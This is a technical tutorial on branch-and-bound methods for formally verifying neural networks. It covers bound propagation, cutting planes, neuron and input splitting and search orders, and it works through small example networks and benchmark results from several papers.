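If a box has no unstable neurons, every replacement in the backward pass is exact. The pass then returns the network's own formula on that box, and step 5 finds its exact minimum. This is why CROWN's fixed slopes were enough on [2, 3] and [3, 4], where the network is 6 − 2x and 2x − 6 respectively.

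These gains depend on recomputing the limits and triangles for each new box. Suppose we keep the triangles built for [0, 4] and change only the limits on x. The linear program's bound on [2, 4] is still −1.5, because the box contains x = 3 and a₃ can still be 1.5 there. The bound would be −1.5 even if we shrank the box to the single point x = 3. A search that split inputs but reused its old triangles would therefore never close the gap.

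Bunel and colleagues compared the two approaches on a network that predicts vehicle collisions and on a deeper one from the aircraft collision avoidance system. They repeatedly shrank a box around the global minimum and plotted the linear program's lower bound at each size, once with the original relaxation and once with a rebuilt one. Rebuilding gave tighter bounds on both networks, especially the deeper one. Looser limits in an early layer make every later triangle bigger, so leaving the limits unchanged loosens the bound more in a deeper network.

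### How fast the error shrinks

Interval arithmetic's error is at most proportional to the width of the box, as in the example run.

While a neuron stays unstable, the height of its triangle also shrinks only in proportion to the width of the neuron's input range. If the input ranges from −w/2 to w/2, the triangle's greatest height above the ReLU is w/4. The height shrinks no faster than the width because the ReLU's bend at 0 is equally sharp at every scale. The advantage of ReLU is that the error is zero once the neuron is stable.

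Smooth activation functions such as tanh behave differently, because a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. The tutorial by Li and colleagues bounds such a stretch with a tangent on one side and a chord, the straight line between its ends, on the other. If the curve's second derivative is at most M in size and the neuron's input range has width w, the chord and the tangent at the midpoint are both within Mw²/8 of the curve. For tanh, M is about 0.77, so the error is at most about 0.015 for a range of width 0.4 and 0.004 for a range of width 0.2.

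The input ranges of all the neurons shrink at least in proportion to the box's width w. Each error that a layer adds or passes on is therefore at most a constant times w², and so is their sum. To make the error a hundred times smaller, we need boxes about ten times narrower, compared with a hundred times narrower if the error is proportional to w.

Products work in the same way. For two quantities x and y with lower limits l_x and l_y, the product (x − l_x)(y − l_y) can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

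xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.

The error is (x − l_x)(y − l_y), which is at most the product of the two widths. Alpha-beta-CROWN can therefore bound formulas that combine a network with, for instance, the equations of motion of the system the network controls.

### Bounds from slope and curvature limits

ReachLipBnB, the method by Entesari and colleagues, computes a box's lower bound by taking the network's output at the centre and subtracting K times the distance from the centre to a corner. K is a Lipschitz constant, a proven limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. The K for the original box is also valid for every smaller box inside it, so the program computes K only once, by solving an optimisation problem built from the network's weights. Each box then needs only one evaluation of the network.

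How well this works depends on K. The example network's steepest slope is 2. With K = 2, the bound on [0, 4] is 2 − 2·2 = −2, and the search finds the exact minimum after 7 boxes. Adding the absolute values of the output weights gives K = 10 instead. The bound on [0, 4] is then 2 − 10·2 = −18, and the search needs 67 boxes to reach a tolerance of 0.1, more than with interval arithmetic.

Entesari and colleagues also tried tightening each bound by dividing the box into four, bounding each part and keeping the lowest result. At a tolerance of 0.01, this reduced the number of splits from about 4,300 to 2,300 but increased the run time from 1.20 to 1.57 seconds. Training the network to have a smaller Lipschitz constant reduced both, to 1,500 splits and 1.06 seconds, but it changes the network rather than the verifier.

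The error of a slope-based bound is proportional to the width of the box. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, improve on this for networks with smooth activations by also using the gradient at the centre and a proven limit γ on the curvature. Their formulas are for maxima. For a minimum, over a box that extends ε in every direction from its centre c, the equivalent lower bound is

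f(c) − ε (|∂f/∂x₁| + … + |∂f/∂x_n|) − γnε²/2,

with the slopes taken at c. The first two terms give the lowest value of the tangent plane in the box, at one of its corners. The network's output at that corner can be at most γnε²/2 above the tangent plane. The bound is therefore never more than γnε² below the true minimum, so halving the box reduces this maximum error to a quarter.

On large boxes the curvature term can make this bound worse than the slope-based one, so Sharifi and Fazlyab compute both and use the better. They tested the combination on a six-input network that controls a small drone. At a tolerance of 0.01, ReachLipBnB needed 4.89 million branches and 679 seconds. The new method needed 0.93 million branches and 386 seconds, so each of its branches took about three times as long. In that test, the new method computed Lipschitz constants with a faster but less accurate technique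 than ReachLipBnB's. With ReachLipBnB's technique, it needed only 0.46 million branches and 181 seconds.

### Constraints on several neurons

Even the best slopes can't make the triangle relaxation exact in general, because it treats each neuron separately. In the example on [0, 4], the linear program reaches its minimum at x = 3 with a₂ = 2 and a₃ = 1.5. Each value lies within its own neuron's triangle, but the two can't occur together. Neuron 3's input is always 1 less than neuron 2's, so when neuron 2 outputs 2, neuron 3 outputs 1.

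A constraint on both neurons can use this. Neuron 3 stays at 0 until a₂ reaches 1, and then rises to 2 as a₂ rises to 3. Therefore

a₃ ≤ 2a₂/3

throughout the box. Adding this inequality to the linear program makes 2a₂ − 3a₃ at least 0, so the objective is at least 2 − x + 4 max(0, x−3). The lower bound rises from −1.5 to −1 without any splitting. Constraints on all three unstable neurons could raise it to the true minimum of 0, but finding the best such constraints is in general as hard as the original problem.

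Shmuel and Katz (2026) propose a compromise in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*. Their method selects two or three unstable neurons from one layer, using a score adapted from a rule for choosing which neuron to split, and bounds weighted sums of their inputs and outputs. To find a valid constant for each bound, it considers every combination of active and inactive states and keeps the weakest result. The method stops at three neurons because there are 4 sign patterns to consider for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.

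In a small network from the paper, bounds on individual neurons put the output between −0.15 and 40.1, which doesn't rule out a negative output. Eight joint constraints on two neurons raise the lower bound to 0.1.

Shmuel and Katz added the method to a verifier called Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness properties of handwritten-digit classifiers, with a time limit of 235 minutes each:

| Bounds used before the first split | Properties settled | Average time when settled |
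| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual neurons only | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints on selected neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint constraints on nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

The average times cover different sets of properties, so the number of properties settled is a better comparison. Much of the gain came from a single network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, where the count rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. But on one network that also contained multiplications and a softmax, constraining nearly all neurons settled all 36 properties, while the selective method settled 29. All three versions of Marabou used only individual bounds after the first split, since computing joint constraints for every subproblem would have taken too long.

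### Cutting planes

The constraint a₃ ≤ 2a₂/3 is a cutting plane, or cut, which is a linear inequality that every real evaluation of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation don't. Solvers for mixed-integer programs generate many cuts automatically. A mixed-integer program for the network gives each unstable neuron a variable δ that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The relaxation also allows values between 0 and 1, and cuts can rule out some of them.

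GCP-CROWN takes cuts from such a solver and includes them in bound propagation, so it can use them on a graphics processor without solving a linear program for each box. But on large networks the solver may run out of time before it finds any cuts. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces BICCOS, which derives cuts from the search itself.

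Suppose that the search has proved a property for all inputs that make neurons 1 and 3 inactive. Any counterexample must then make at least one of them active, so

δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1.

This inequality does exclude real inputs, but only ones for which the property is already proved. It is valid everywhere else in the search. In general, if the proof covers a set P of active neurons and a set N of inactive ones, the cut is

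(sum of δ over P) − (sum of δ over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P.

The cut is useless in the search that produced it. If that search split neuron 1 first, every subproblem on the other side of that split already has δ₁ = 1, which satisfies the inequality. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten its cuts by dropping the neurons that contributed least to the proof and computing the lower bound again. If the property still holds with only neuron 3 fixed as inactive, the cut becomes δ₃ = 1, which helps wherever neuron 3 is still unstable. BICCOS also runs several short searches with different splits before the main one, because a cut from one search can help in the others.

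Zhou and colleagues ran it alongside GCP-CROWN and β-CROWN, which combines optimised slopes with neuron splits but uses no cuts. The table shows how many properties each proved on three competition benchmarks:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

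On oval22, which has smaller networks, most of the improvement came from the solver's cuts. On the two larger benchmarks, those cuts didn't help, and BICCOS proved only five or six more properties than β-CROWN. Many properties on cifar100-2024 remained unproved.

In the paper's measurements, adding the preliminary searches to the basic version of BICCOS raised the share of proved properties by at most half a percentage point on any of ten benchmarks, and lowered it on four. These results don't support the paper's claim that the searches improve performance significantly. The inferred cuts and their shortening seem to account for most of the benefit on large networks.

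### Tightness against time per box

A tighter bound is worth computing if it saves more time on later boxes than it takes. Early results favoured tight bounds. Bunel and colleagues split neurons and rebuilt the linear relaxation each time, spending an average of 1.69 seconds on each subproblem, compared with 0.0015 seconds for Planet. Both methods used the same triangles and the same kind of split, but theirs still solved significantly more of the aircraft properties in the same time.

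Three years later, Xu and colleagues gained more by making each bound cheaper. They compared optimised slopes with BaBSR, a program that solves linear programs, on image classifiers. Both programs split neurons and used the same basic rule to choose them. The figures are averages per property, with a limit of one hour:

| Problems | BaBSR: time | BaBSR: subproblems | Optimised slopes: time | Optimised slopes: subproblems |
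| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base network, easy | 523 s | 585 | 12 s | 2,589 |
| Base network, hard | 2,875 s | 1,843 | 634 s | 96,755 |
| Deep network | 2,855 s | 365 | 82 s | 1,439 |

On the easy problems, where neither program ran out of time, the program using optimised slopes needed over four times as many subproblems as the one using linear programs but was 44 times faster. It took about 5 milliseconds per subproblem instead of 0.9 seconds. Part of this advantage comes from the hardware, because a graphics processor can bound hundreds of subproblems together, while the linear programs run on an ordinary processor. Splitting in large batches probably also creates some subproblems that a more selective search would avoid.

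On the hard problems, BaBSR ran out of time on 35% of the properties and the new program on 13%. Without the time limit, BaBSR's average time and number of subproblems on these problems would have been higher than the table shows.

Counting boxes alone can therefore be misleading. In a test by Sharifi and Fazlyab on a small controller with two inputs, CROWN needed no splitting but took 3.3 seconds, while their curvature-based method averaged 3.5 branches and took only 0.04 seconds. Interval arithmetic averaged 8.5 branches and took 15.6 seconds. The controller had just 20 hidden neurons, so a backward pass involves very little arithmetic. Most of CROWN's time was probably software overhead, which would matter much less on a large network.

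## How boxes are split

Line 6 of the loop can split a box in many ways, and a poor choice can create many more boxes. The example network has only one input, so we only had to decide where to cut. With several inputs, the search also has to choose which coordinate to cut, or it can split a neuron instead of the input box.

Bunel and colleagues illustrate the options with a network that has two inputs and two neurons:

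y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

Both inputs lie between −2 and 2, and the task is to prove that y > −5. The two neurons' inputs always have opposite signs, so y equals −|x₁ + x₂|. Its minimum is −4, which it reaches at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Interval arithmetic allows both neurons to output 4 at once, so it gives a lower bound of −8.

### Input splits

The simplest rule halves the longest edge of the box. In the two-neuron network, as long as both neurons are unstable, the interval bound is minus the sum of the box's side lengths. Halving the x₁ edge gives two boxes that measure 2 by 4, each with a bound of −6. The x₂ edge is now the longest, and halving it gives four squares, each with a bound of −4. The search therefore proves the property after 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 boxes. If the second round had halved the x₁ edge again, the boxes would measure 1 by 4 and have a bound of exactly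 −5. The property requires a bound above −5, so the search would need a third round, for a total of 15 boxes.

Which edge of a box is longest depends on the units of the inputs. If a network receives a speed between 0 and 500 mph and an angle between −π and π radians, the longest-edge rule halves the speed range seven times before it splits the angle range, even if the speed hardly affects the output. Rescaling the inputs helps, but the choice of edge still doesn't take into account how the network uses them.

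Alpha-beta-CROWN offers another rule that uses the linear lower bound from the backward pass. Let a_i be the slope of that bound in coordinate i. Li and colleagues split the coordinate with the largest value of

|a_i| (u_i − l_i),

which is how much the linear bound changes from one end of the coordinate's range to the other. If the bound changes by 0.001 per mph and by 1 per radian, the speed scores 0.5 and the angle about 6.3, so the program splits the angle.

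The score is only a guide to what a split will gain. The linear bound takes its lowest value at one corner of the box, and one of the two halves still contains that corner. The bound for this half can improve only if the smaller box gives a tighter relaxation. Li and colleagues usually prefer this rule to halving the longest edge, but say it isn't always better. The rule gives no guidance when the linear bound is flat, for example. It could also leave a coordinate with zero slope unsplit indefinitely, so the earlier termination proof, which relied on splitting the longest edge, doesn't apply.

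BaBSB, a program by Bunel and colleagues, chooses which coordinate to split by first trying each one. It halves the box along that coordinate, computes a quick lower bound for each half and records the smaller bound. It then splits the coordinate with the highest recorded bound. In the two-neuron network, suppose the box measures 2 by 4 and BaBSB computes its quick bounds with interval arithmetic. Halving x₁ would give −5 and halving x₂ would give −4, so it chooses x₂.

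The fast bound comes from a backward pass in which each unstable neuron's lower line is parallel to the triangle's upper line. BaBSB uses this bound only to choose the split, then bounds the two halves with linear programs. A box with n coordinates requires 2n fast bounds, which is 10 for an aircraft network with five inputs and 1,568 for a 784-pixel image.

### Neuron splits

Splitting a neuron creates two subproblems. On the active side, the neuron's input z is at least 0 and its output is z. On the inactive side, z is at most 0 and the output is 0. The neuron is linear in each subproblem, so neither needs a triangle relaxation for it.

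The resulting sets of inputs are usually not boxes. The boundary z = 0 of a neuron in the first layer is flat, but it can cut through the box at any angle. The boundary of a deeper neuron can bend wherever an earlier neuron switches on or off. Some combinations of splits contain no inputs, which never happens when a box is halved. In the example network with one input, neuron 2 is inactive only if x is at most 1, and neuron 3 is active only if x is at least 2, so no input gives both. The search can discard such a combination once it has proved that the combination is empty.

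In the two-neuron network, suppose we split the first neuron. On the inactive side, it outputs 0 and the second neuron outputs at most 4, so the interval bound is −4. On the active side, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, so the second neuron, whose input is −(x₁ + x₂), must be inactive. Using this fact raises the bound from −8 to −4, and the proof takes three subproblems instead of seven boxes. If we recorded only that the first neuron is active, the bound would stay at −8, because the interval bound still allows both neurons to output 4.

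The triangle relaxation needs no split here. The neurons' upper lines are (4 + x₁ + x₂)/2 and (4 − x₁ − x₂)/2, whose sum is always 4, so the lower bound for the whole box is −4. In their 2020 paper, Bunel and colleagues give this bound as −3, which must be a mistake because the output at (2, 2) is −4.

### Carrying a split into the bound

It is easy to see by hand that x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 settles the second neuron, but a program needs a general method. Interval arithmetic cannot represent a condition that involves several inputs. Linear bound propagation has a similar difficulty, as *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) points out. It relaxes each neuron separately, so splitting a neuron may not tighten the bound unless the program also uses the split's condition.

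β-CROWN does this with a multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 for each split neuron. In the two-neuron network, β(x₁ + x₂) cannot be negative on the active side, so adding it to the second neuron's input gives an upper limit:

−(x₁ + x₂) ≤ −(x₁ + x₂) + β(x₁ + x₂).

The right-hand side can be as high as 4 when β = 0, but it is 0 everywhere when β = 1, which proves that the second neuron is inactive.

The method adds a term to the expression for the lower bound, −βz on the active side and +βz on the inactive side. This term cannot be positive where the split's condition holds, so the new expression is still a valid lower bound for every input in the subproblem. For inputs outside the subproblem, the term can raise the expression, so those inputs lower the minimum less.

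The one-input example shows how much this can matter. Before any split, its best linear bound on [0, 4] is −1.5. On the inactive side of neuron 2, where x ≤ 1, that neuron's output is 0 and the backward pass gives

f(x) ≥ 2 − 5x/2 + 4α₄(x − 3).

If we minimise the right-hand side over the whole of [0, 4], the best slope, α₄ = 5/8, gives a bound of only −5.5. The split has made the computed bound worse because the expression treats neuron 2 as inactive even at x = 3, where it is active and adds 4 to the output.

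Now we add β(x − 1), which is never positive on the inactive side. With α₄ = 0, the results are:

| β | Right-hand side | Lowest value on [0, 4] |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 − 5x/2 | −8, at x = 4 |
| 1 | 1 − 3x/2 | −5, at x = 4 |
| 5/2 | −1/2 | −0.5, everywhere |
| 4 | 3x/2 − 2 | −2, at x = 0 |

Each row is a valid bound for x ≤ 1, and the best is −0.5. In a deep network, when the backward pass reaches a split neuron, it adds β to that neuron's coefficient or subtracts it, then continues as usual. The program improves the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient steps. Stopping early makes the bound looser but still valid.

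If the limits l and u of the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as the linear program with the split conditions included. Once the search has split every unstable neuron, no triangle relaxations are left, so the best multipliers give the subproblem's exact minimum.

The true minimum for x ≤ 1 is 1, but the bound is −0.5. The remaining error comes from neuron 3, whose upper line is still based on x going as high as 4. Recomputing the limits would show that neurons 3 and 4 are inactive and raise the bound to 1. For most networks, however, β-CROWN computes these limits only once, before the first split, and then updates only those of the neurons it splits. This makes the bounds looser but lets the program process many more subproblems in the same time.

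### Scoring the neurons

A large network can have thousands of unstable neurons, so bounding both sides of every possible split would take too long. Early programs chose splits more simply. Reluplex repeatedly repairs an assignment of values to the neurons and splits a neuron when it has repaired that neuron's values too often. Planet has no rule for ranking neurons.

BaBSR, introduced by Bunel and colleagues in 2020, estimates the effect of every neuron split from a single backward pass. Let c be the coefficient of the neuron's output in that pass, b the neuron's bias, and s = u/(u − l) the slope of the triangle's upper line. Let h = −ul/(u − l) be the height of that line at z = 0. In this notation, the score is

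|min(−scb, (1 − s)cb) + h max(0, −c)|.

Before the split, the neuron's bias contributes scb to the lower bound. The split changes this contribution to 0 on the inactive side and to cb on the active side. The first term is the worse of these two changes. The second term is how much the bound regains when the upper line disappears, which matters only if c is negative. BaBSR then splits the neuron with the highest score.

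The score leaves out the effects on earlier layers and on the input's coefficients. Bunel and colleagues defend this by saying that the included terms usually dominate when the weights in each layer have similar sizes. Applying the formula to the one-input example on [0, 4] shows how rough the estimate can be:

| Neuron | Split at | Score | Bounds on the two sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | x = 1 | 0.5 | 1 and −1 |
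| 3 | x = 2 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 4 | x = 3 | 9 | 0 and 0 |

The last column uses recomputed limits and optimised slopes. Splitting neuron 4, which has the highest score, raises the overall lower bound to 0, the true minimum. Splitting neuron 3 would do the same, but its score is 0 because the two terms cancel.

BaBSR also avoids splitting neurons in a large convolutional layer with a small kernel, whose weight matrix is mostly zeros, until the other scores are small. When all the scores are close to zero, it treats them as unreliable and makes a different choice, such as a random neuron.

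FSB, the standard rule in alpha-beta-CROWN, shortlists neurons with high BaBSR scores and computes a tighter bound for both sides of each split before choosing one. Other researchers have trained graph neural networks to pick neurons. According to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), these learned rules need training beforehand and are typically tied to the kind of problems they were trained on.

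### The 2018 test on aircraft networks

To find out which parts of a verifier matter most, Bunel and colleagues compared several programs on 188 properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Each program had one processor core and two hours per property. These four programs used the same triangle relaxation:

| Program | What it splits | How it chooses | Recomputes limits after a split |
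| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaBSB | input | cheap bounds for every coordinate | yes |
| BaB | input | longest edge | yes |
| reluBaB | neuron | first unstable neuron in the first layer that has one | yes |
| Planet | neuron | no ranking | no |

Reluplex, the best of the earlier programs, settled 79.26% of the 188 properties within two hours. BaBSB settled 185 of them (98.40%) within one hour, and it reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time.

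BaBSB and BaB differ only in how they choose which coordinate to split. On a subset of 20 properties, BaBSB needed about a tenth as many boxes as BaB. Although BaBSB tries every coordinate, it averaged 1.81 seconds per box, compared with 2.11 for BaB. BaB, which splits inputs, and reluBaB, which splits neurons, performed similarly, so splitting inputs made little difference by itself. Its main benefit here was that it allowed BaBSB's method of choosing coordinates.

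Bunel and colleagues infer from reluBaB's lead over Planet that the rest of the improvement came from recomputing the limits. Their separate measurements of the bounds suggest that recomputing probably did help, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. ReluBaB also tests random inputs for counterexamples, while Planet reports one only after fixing the state of every neuron. Planet found none of the counterexamples in this set. The programs also used different software to solve their linear programs, and the 2020 paper includes a warning to take this into account.

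The result is now mainly of historical interest, since several programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the 2026 competition.

### When to split inputs and when to split neurons

Input splits become less effective as the number of inputs grows. Halving every coordinate once creates 2⁵ = 32 boxes for five inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 784-pixel image. Each split also achieves less. If a neuron gives all 784 pixels weights of the same size and every pixel can change by the same amount, halving one pixel's range narrows the neuron's input range by only 1/1,568, or about 0.06%. A neuron split changes the neuron's range directly.

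The experiments in the 2020 paper agree with this. Bunel and colleagues tested two convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits, one with 1,226 ReLU neurons and one with 4,804, on properties selected because a mixed-integer solver could settle them within 100 seconds. With the same time limit, BaBSB settled some of them, but far fewer than the solver, while BaBSR did better than the solver.

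However, splitting neurons was not enough by itself. Reluplex, Planet and reluBaB also split neurons but ran out of time on every property here. ReluBaB recomputes every limit with linear programs, which takes too long on networks of this size. BaBSR computes its limits with faster methods and solves a linear program only for the final bound.

On the full set of properties for the larger network, BaBSR clearly outperformed the mixed-integer solver. On the smaller network, it was faster on easy properties but slightly worse on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become less reliable after many splits. Each linear program took over five seconds on the larger network, so the search may never have made enough splits there for this to matter.

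Which method works best depends on more than the number of inputs. The paper also includes TwinStream, a set of artificial networks with 5 to 25 inputs, in which neurons in the same layer are strongly correlated. The programs that split inputs did worst on these networks, although the networks were small. BaBSR also did poorly, because splitting one neuron can fix many others and its score doesn't include this effect. The two-neuron network is an extreme case, where fixing either neuron fixes the other. A variant called BaBSRL, which uses linear programs to recompute the limits of only one layer, did better than both BaBSR and reluBaB, but the mixed-integer solver did best of all.

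### Looking more than one split ahead

A split that seems useful may make little difference once the search has made the next one. Davis and colleagues therefore try out two successive splits before choosing. In Marabou, which runs on ordinary processors, their method works as follows:

1. Select ten unstable neurons whose limits suggest that their state is especially uncertain.
2. For each one, create the active and inactive sides and propagate the bounds.
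3. Split each side again with an ordinary scoring rule, and count how many unstable neurons become stable.
4. Combine the results for the two sides, and split the neuron with the highest total.

If the two sides have scores a and b, the combined score is ab/(a + b + 1). A split that fixes nine neurons on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8, while one that fixes five on each scores about 2.3, so the formula favours splits that make both sides easier. The search uses lookahead only for the first five levels of splits, because a bad choice there affects the most subproblems.

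The trial splits can also tighten a neuron's limits. If a neuron's input is at least 0.2 on one side of a split and at least 0.5 on the other, it is at least 0.2 everywhere, so the neuron is active and needs no split. Davis and colleagues use this in Marabou but not in alpha-beta-CROWN, where they consider it unsound because that program's bounds can become looser when neurons' limits tighten. That explanation is unconvincing, because a limit that holds on both sides holds everywhere, however loose it is. The program could keep the old limit if the new one is worse.

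In Marabou, lookahead improved the results on some benchmarks much more than on others. The table compares BaBSR's rule with and without it, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem:

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved with BaBSR | Solved with lookahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAP, properties defined by neuron states | 235 | 30 | 47 |
| NN4Sys, networks used in computer systems | 120 | 80 | 80 |
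| MNIST, 20 layers of 20 neurons | 500 | 183 | 192 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 500 | 370 | 369 |

The paper's headline figure, a 57% gain on NAP, depends on the settings. Several other versions solved only 36 problems, a gain of 20%. Lookahead can also take more time than it saves. On one easy problem it raised the time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, while on a hard one it cut it from 538 to 66 seconds.

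In alpha-beta-CROWN, Davis and colleagues compared lookahead with FSB, which already tries one split ahead. Over six image classifiers, lookahead solved only two more problems in total, but it was faster. For properties that required splitting, the paper reports average speed-ups of 15% to 24%. The average times in the same table fell by only 8% to 22%, perhaps because the reported speed-ups are averages over individual problems.

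### Splitting other activations

The natural place to split a ReLU is z = 0, where its two linear pieces meet. A smooth activation such as tanh has no linear pieces, so no single split makes its linear bounds exact, but we can still divide its input range at some value p and treat z ≤ p and z ≥ p separately. Splitting at the midpoint reduces the earlier limit on the error from a chord and a tangent to a quarter, because that limit is proportional to the square of the range's width. The condition z ≤ p or z ≥ p can enter the bound through a multiplier as before, with z − p in place of z.

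GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues published in 2025, extends branch-and-bound from ReLU to general nonlinear functions, including those with more than one input. For the product xy, for example, halving the range of x halves the maximum error of the linear bound.

For a controller that repeatedly acts on a physical system, the search can also split the system's state at a later time step. CLIPPER, the program by Akinwande and colleagues, splits both these states and the controller's neurons. Each state split narrows the range of one state variable, which tightens the bounds on every part of the system's equations that uses that variable.

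### Cutting the input where a neuron switches

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) combines input splits, which keep the calculation simple, with neuron splits, which remove a neuron's triangle relaxation. It cuts the input set along the boundary where a chosen neuron switches on.

Their example is a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1:

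max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x).

The task is to prove that the output is at most 1. The second neuron switches along the diagonal y = x, which no cut parallel to an axis can follow. If we keep dividing the input into smaller squares, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1 + w/2 for a square of width w in the corner at (1, 1). This bound is always above 1, so the search would never finish. A single cut along y = x makes the second neuron linear on both sides, where the output is either y or x.

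Bound propagation requires a box, but the cut leaves two triangles, so Hjort and Rezine's program, DCut, rotates the coordinates to make one of them proportional to y − x. A small linear program finds the range of each new coordinate, and an extra linear layer converts the new coordinates back to the original inputs. The rotated box contains some points outside the triangle, so the first pass gives a loose upper bound of 1.5, but it also determines the second neuron's state. DCut uses that state when it repeats the calculation in the original coordinates, which gives the exact upper bound of 1.

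DCut uses linear lower and upper bounds on the input to a deeper neuron, because that input is usually not a linear function of x. The neuron must be active where the lower bound is at least 0 and inactive where the upper bound is at most 0. A third region may lie between these two, where the neuron is still unstable. The program also checks the regions for counterexamples, but Hjort and Rezine don't guarantee that it terminates.

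ReluVal, a 2018 program by Wang and colleagues, splits one coordinate at a time. On the ACAS Xu networks, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of cases. In one of those cases, DCut's proof used 17,532 subproblems and ReluVal's used 621,592. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because solving its linear programs takes longer than simple halving. ReluVal is also old, so it's unclear whether DCut's cuts would help a current verifier.

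### Reusing what earlier splits proved

One search can use both input splits and neuron splits. A program can first try to settle a box with neuron splits and halve the box only if it runs out of time. It then normally starts again on both halves and discards the results of the first attempt.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that reuses earlier results. When the search proves that no counterexample exists for some combination of active and inactive neurons, it records the combination as a conflict. A conflict proved for a box also holds for every smaller box inside it, as long as the property and the network stay the same, so the search can reuse it after splitting the box.

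In the one-input example, neuron 2 cannot be inactive while neuron 3 is active. If the search records this conflict on [0, 4], it can reuse it on [0, 2] and [2, 4]. A SAT solver, a program that checks combinations of true-or-false statements, derives consequences from the recorded conflicts. Once the search makes neuron 3 active, the solver can deduce that neuron 2 must be active too. If the current splits contain a whole conflict, the search discards the subproblem without calculating another bound.

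Elsaleh and colleagues added conflict reuse to Marabou and tested it on 491 problems from training a certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. The first attempt at each problem had a five-second limit. If it failed, the program halved the box's longest edge and gave the next attempts 1.5 times as long. Reusing conflicts reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds and raised the number of problems solved from 489 to 491. The program recorded only about eight conflicts per problem on average, but each one can rule out a large part of the search.

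They also used it to find how far the pixels of a handwritten digit can change before the network's answer changes. This requires a series of searches over boxes of different sizes, and each search can reuse conflicts only from larger boxes. For 1,000 images, the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.

The benefit was much smaller in a third test, where the task was to find a minimal set of pixels that determines how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced reusable conflicts. For those images, reusing the conflicts reduced the average size of the set from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

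## Breadth-first and other orders of search

Line 5 of the loop takes one box off the list, and Bunel and colleagues leave open which one. Call a box open while it is on the list, neither split nor pruned. Three orders are common:

- **Breadth-first** search splits every open box of one level before it starts on the next level.
- **Best-first** search always splits the open box with the smallest lower bound.
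- **Depth-first** search always splits one of the newest boxes, so it finishes one branch before starting another.

Both global bounds stay valid in any search order, because the earlier proof doesn't depend on which box comes next. The order does affect running time, memory use and how soon the search finds a good answer. Bunel and colleagues used best-first search in their experiments. As far as they could tell, the older programs Reluplex and Planet didn't prioritize any box over another.

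On the example network with a tolerance of 0.1, best-first search bounds 35 boxes and the breadth-first run bounds 39. The breadth-first run checks the gap once per level, so it splits all three boxes of width 1/32 around x = 3, including two whose lower bounds of −0.0625 are already within the tolerance. Best-first search splits only the third, whose lower bound is −0.125.

Depth-first search never finishes on this example with the loop as written. If it takes the left half first, it splits [2, 3], then [2.5, 3], then [2.75, 3], and so on towards x = 3. A box of width w there has a lower bound of −2w, which is always below 0, so the search never prunes it. Meanwhile [3, 4] stays on the list with a lower bound of −4, so the gap remains 4.

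We can fix this by setting a box aside as soon as its lower bound is at least U − ε. U can only fall afterwards, so the box can't contain an output more than ε below the final incumbent's value. L must then account for the boxes set aside. With this rule, each of the three orders bounds 35 boxes. But after 17 boxes, L is −0.5 with best-first search, −1 with breadth-first and −2 with depth-first.

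Depth-first search needs the least memory. If every split makes two halves, it keeps at most one waiting box per level plus the newest pair, which is 31 boxes at level 30. Breadth-first search could have a billion open boxes at that level. Best-first search can also build a very long list, because it keeps every box whose bound is slightly above the smallest. A box of images with 784 pixels has 1,568 limits, or about 6 kilobytes at four bytes each, so a million boxes take 6 gigabytes. Storing the limits of 6,756 neurons for each box would add 54 gigabytes.

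### The boxes that every order must split

No order can finish the example in fewer than 35 boxes. Suppose that a box's lower bound and the place where we cut it depend only on the box itself, and that neither half ever has a lower bound below that of the box it came from. Then every order must split every box whose lower bound is below f* − ε, where f* is the global minimum. U is never below f*, whatever the incumbent, so the gap stays above ε while such a box is open, and the search can't prune the box, set it aside or stop. The same is true of the larger boxes that the search must cut to reach it, because their lower bounds are no higher, so every order reaches it.

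In the example, 17 boxes have lower bounds below −0.1. Splitting them creates 34 boxes, and the original makes 35.

Best-first search splits few boxes outside this set. It always splits a box whose lower bound equals L, and L never exceeds f*, so any extra box it splits has a lower bound between f* − ε and f*. It splits such boxes only while the incumbent is above the minimum. The other orders can also split boxes with lower bounds above f*, which a better incumbent would have pruned.

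Entesari and colleagues also argue that choosing the box with the lowest bound always improves the global lower bound. This is slightly overstated, because at one point in the example three boxes share the lowest bound of −1, and L rises only once the search has split all three. But L can't rise until the search has split the boxes that determine it, so splitting others first only delays the improvement.

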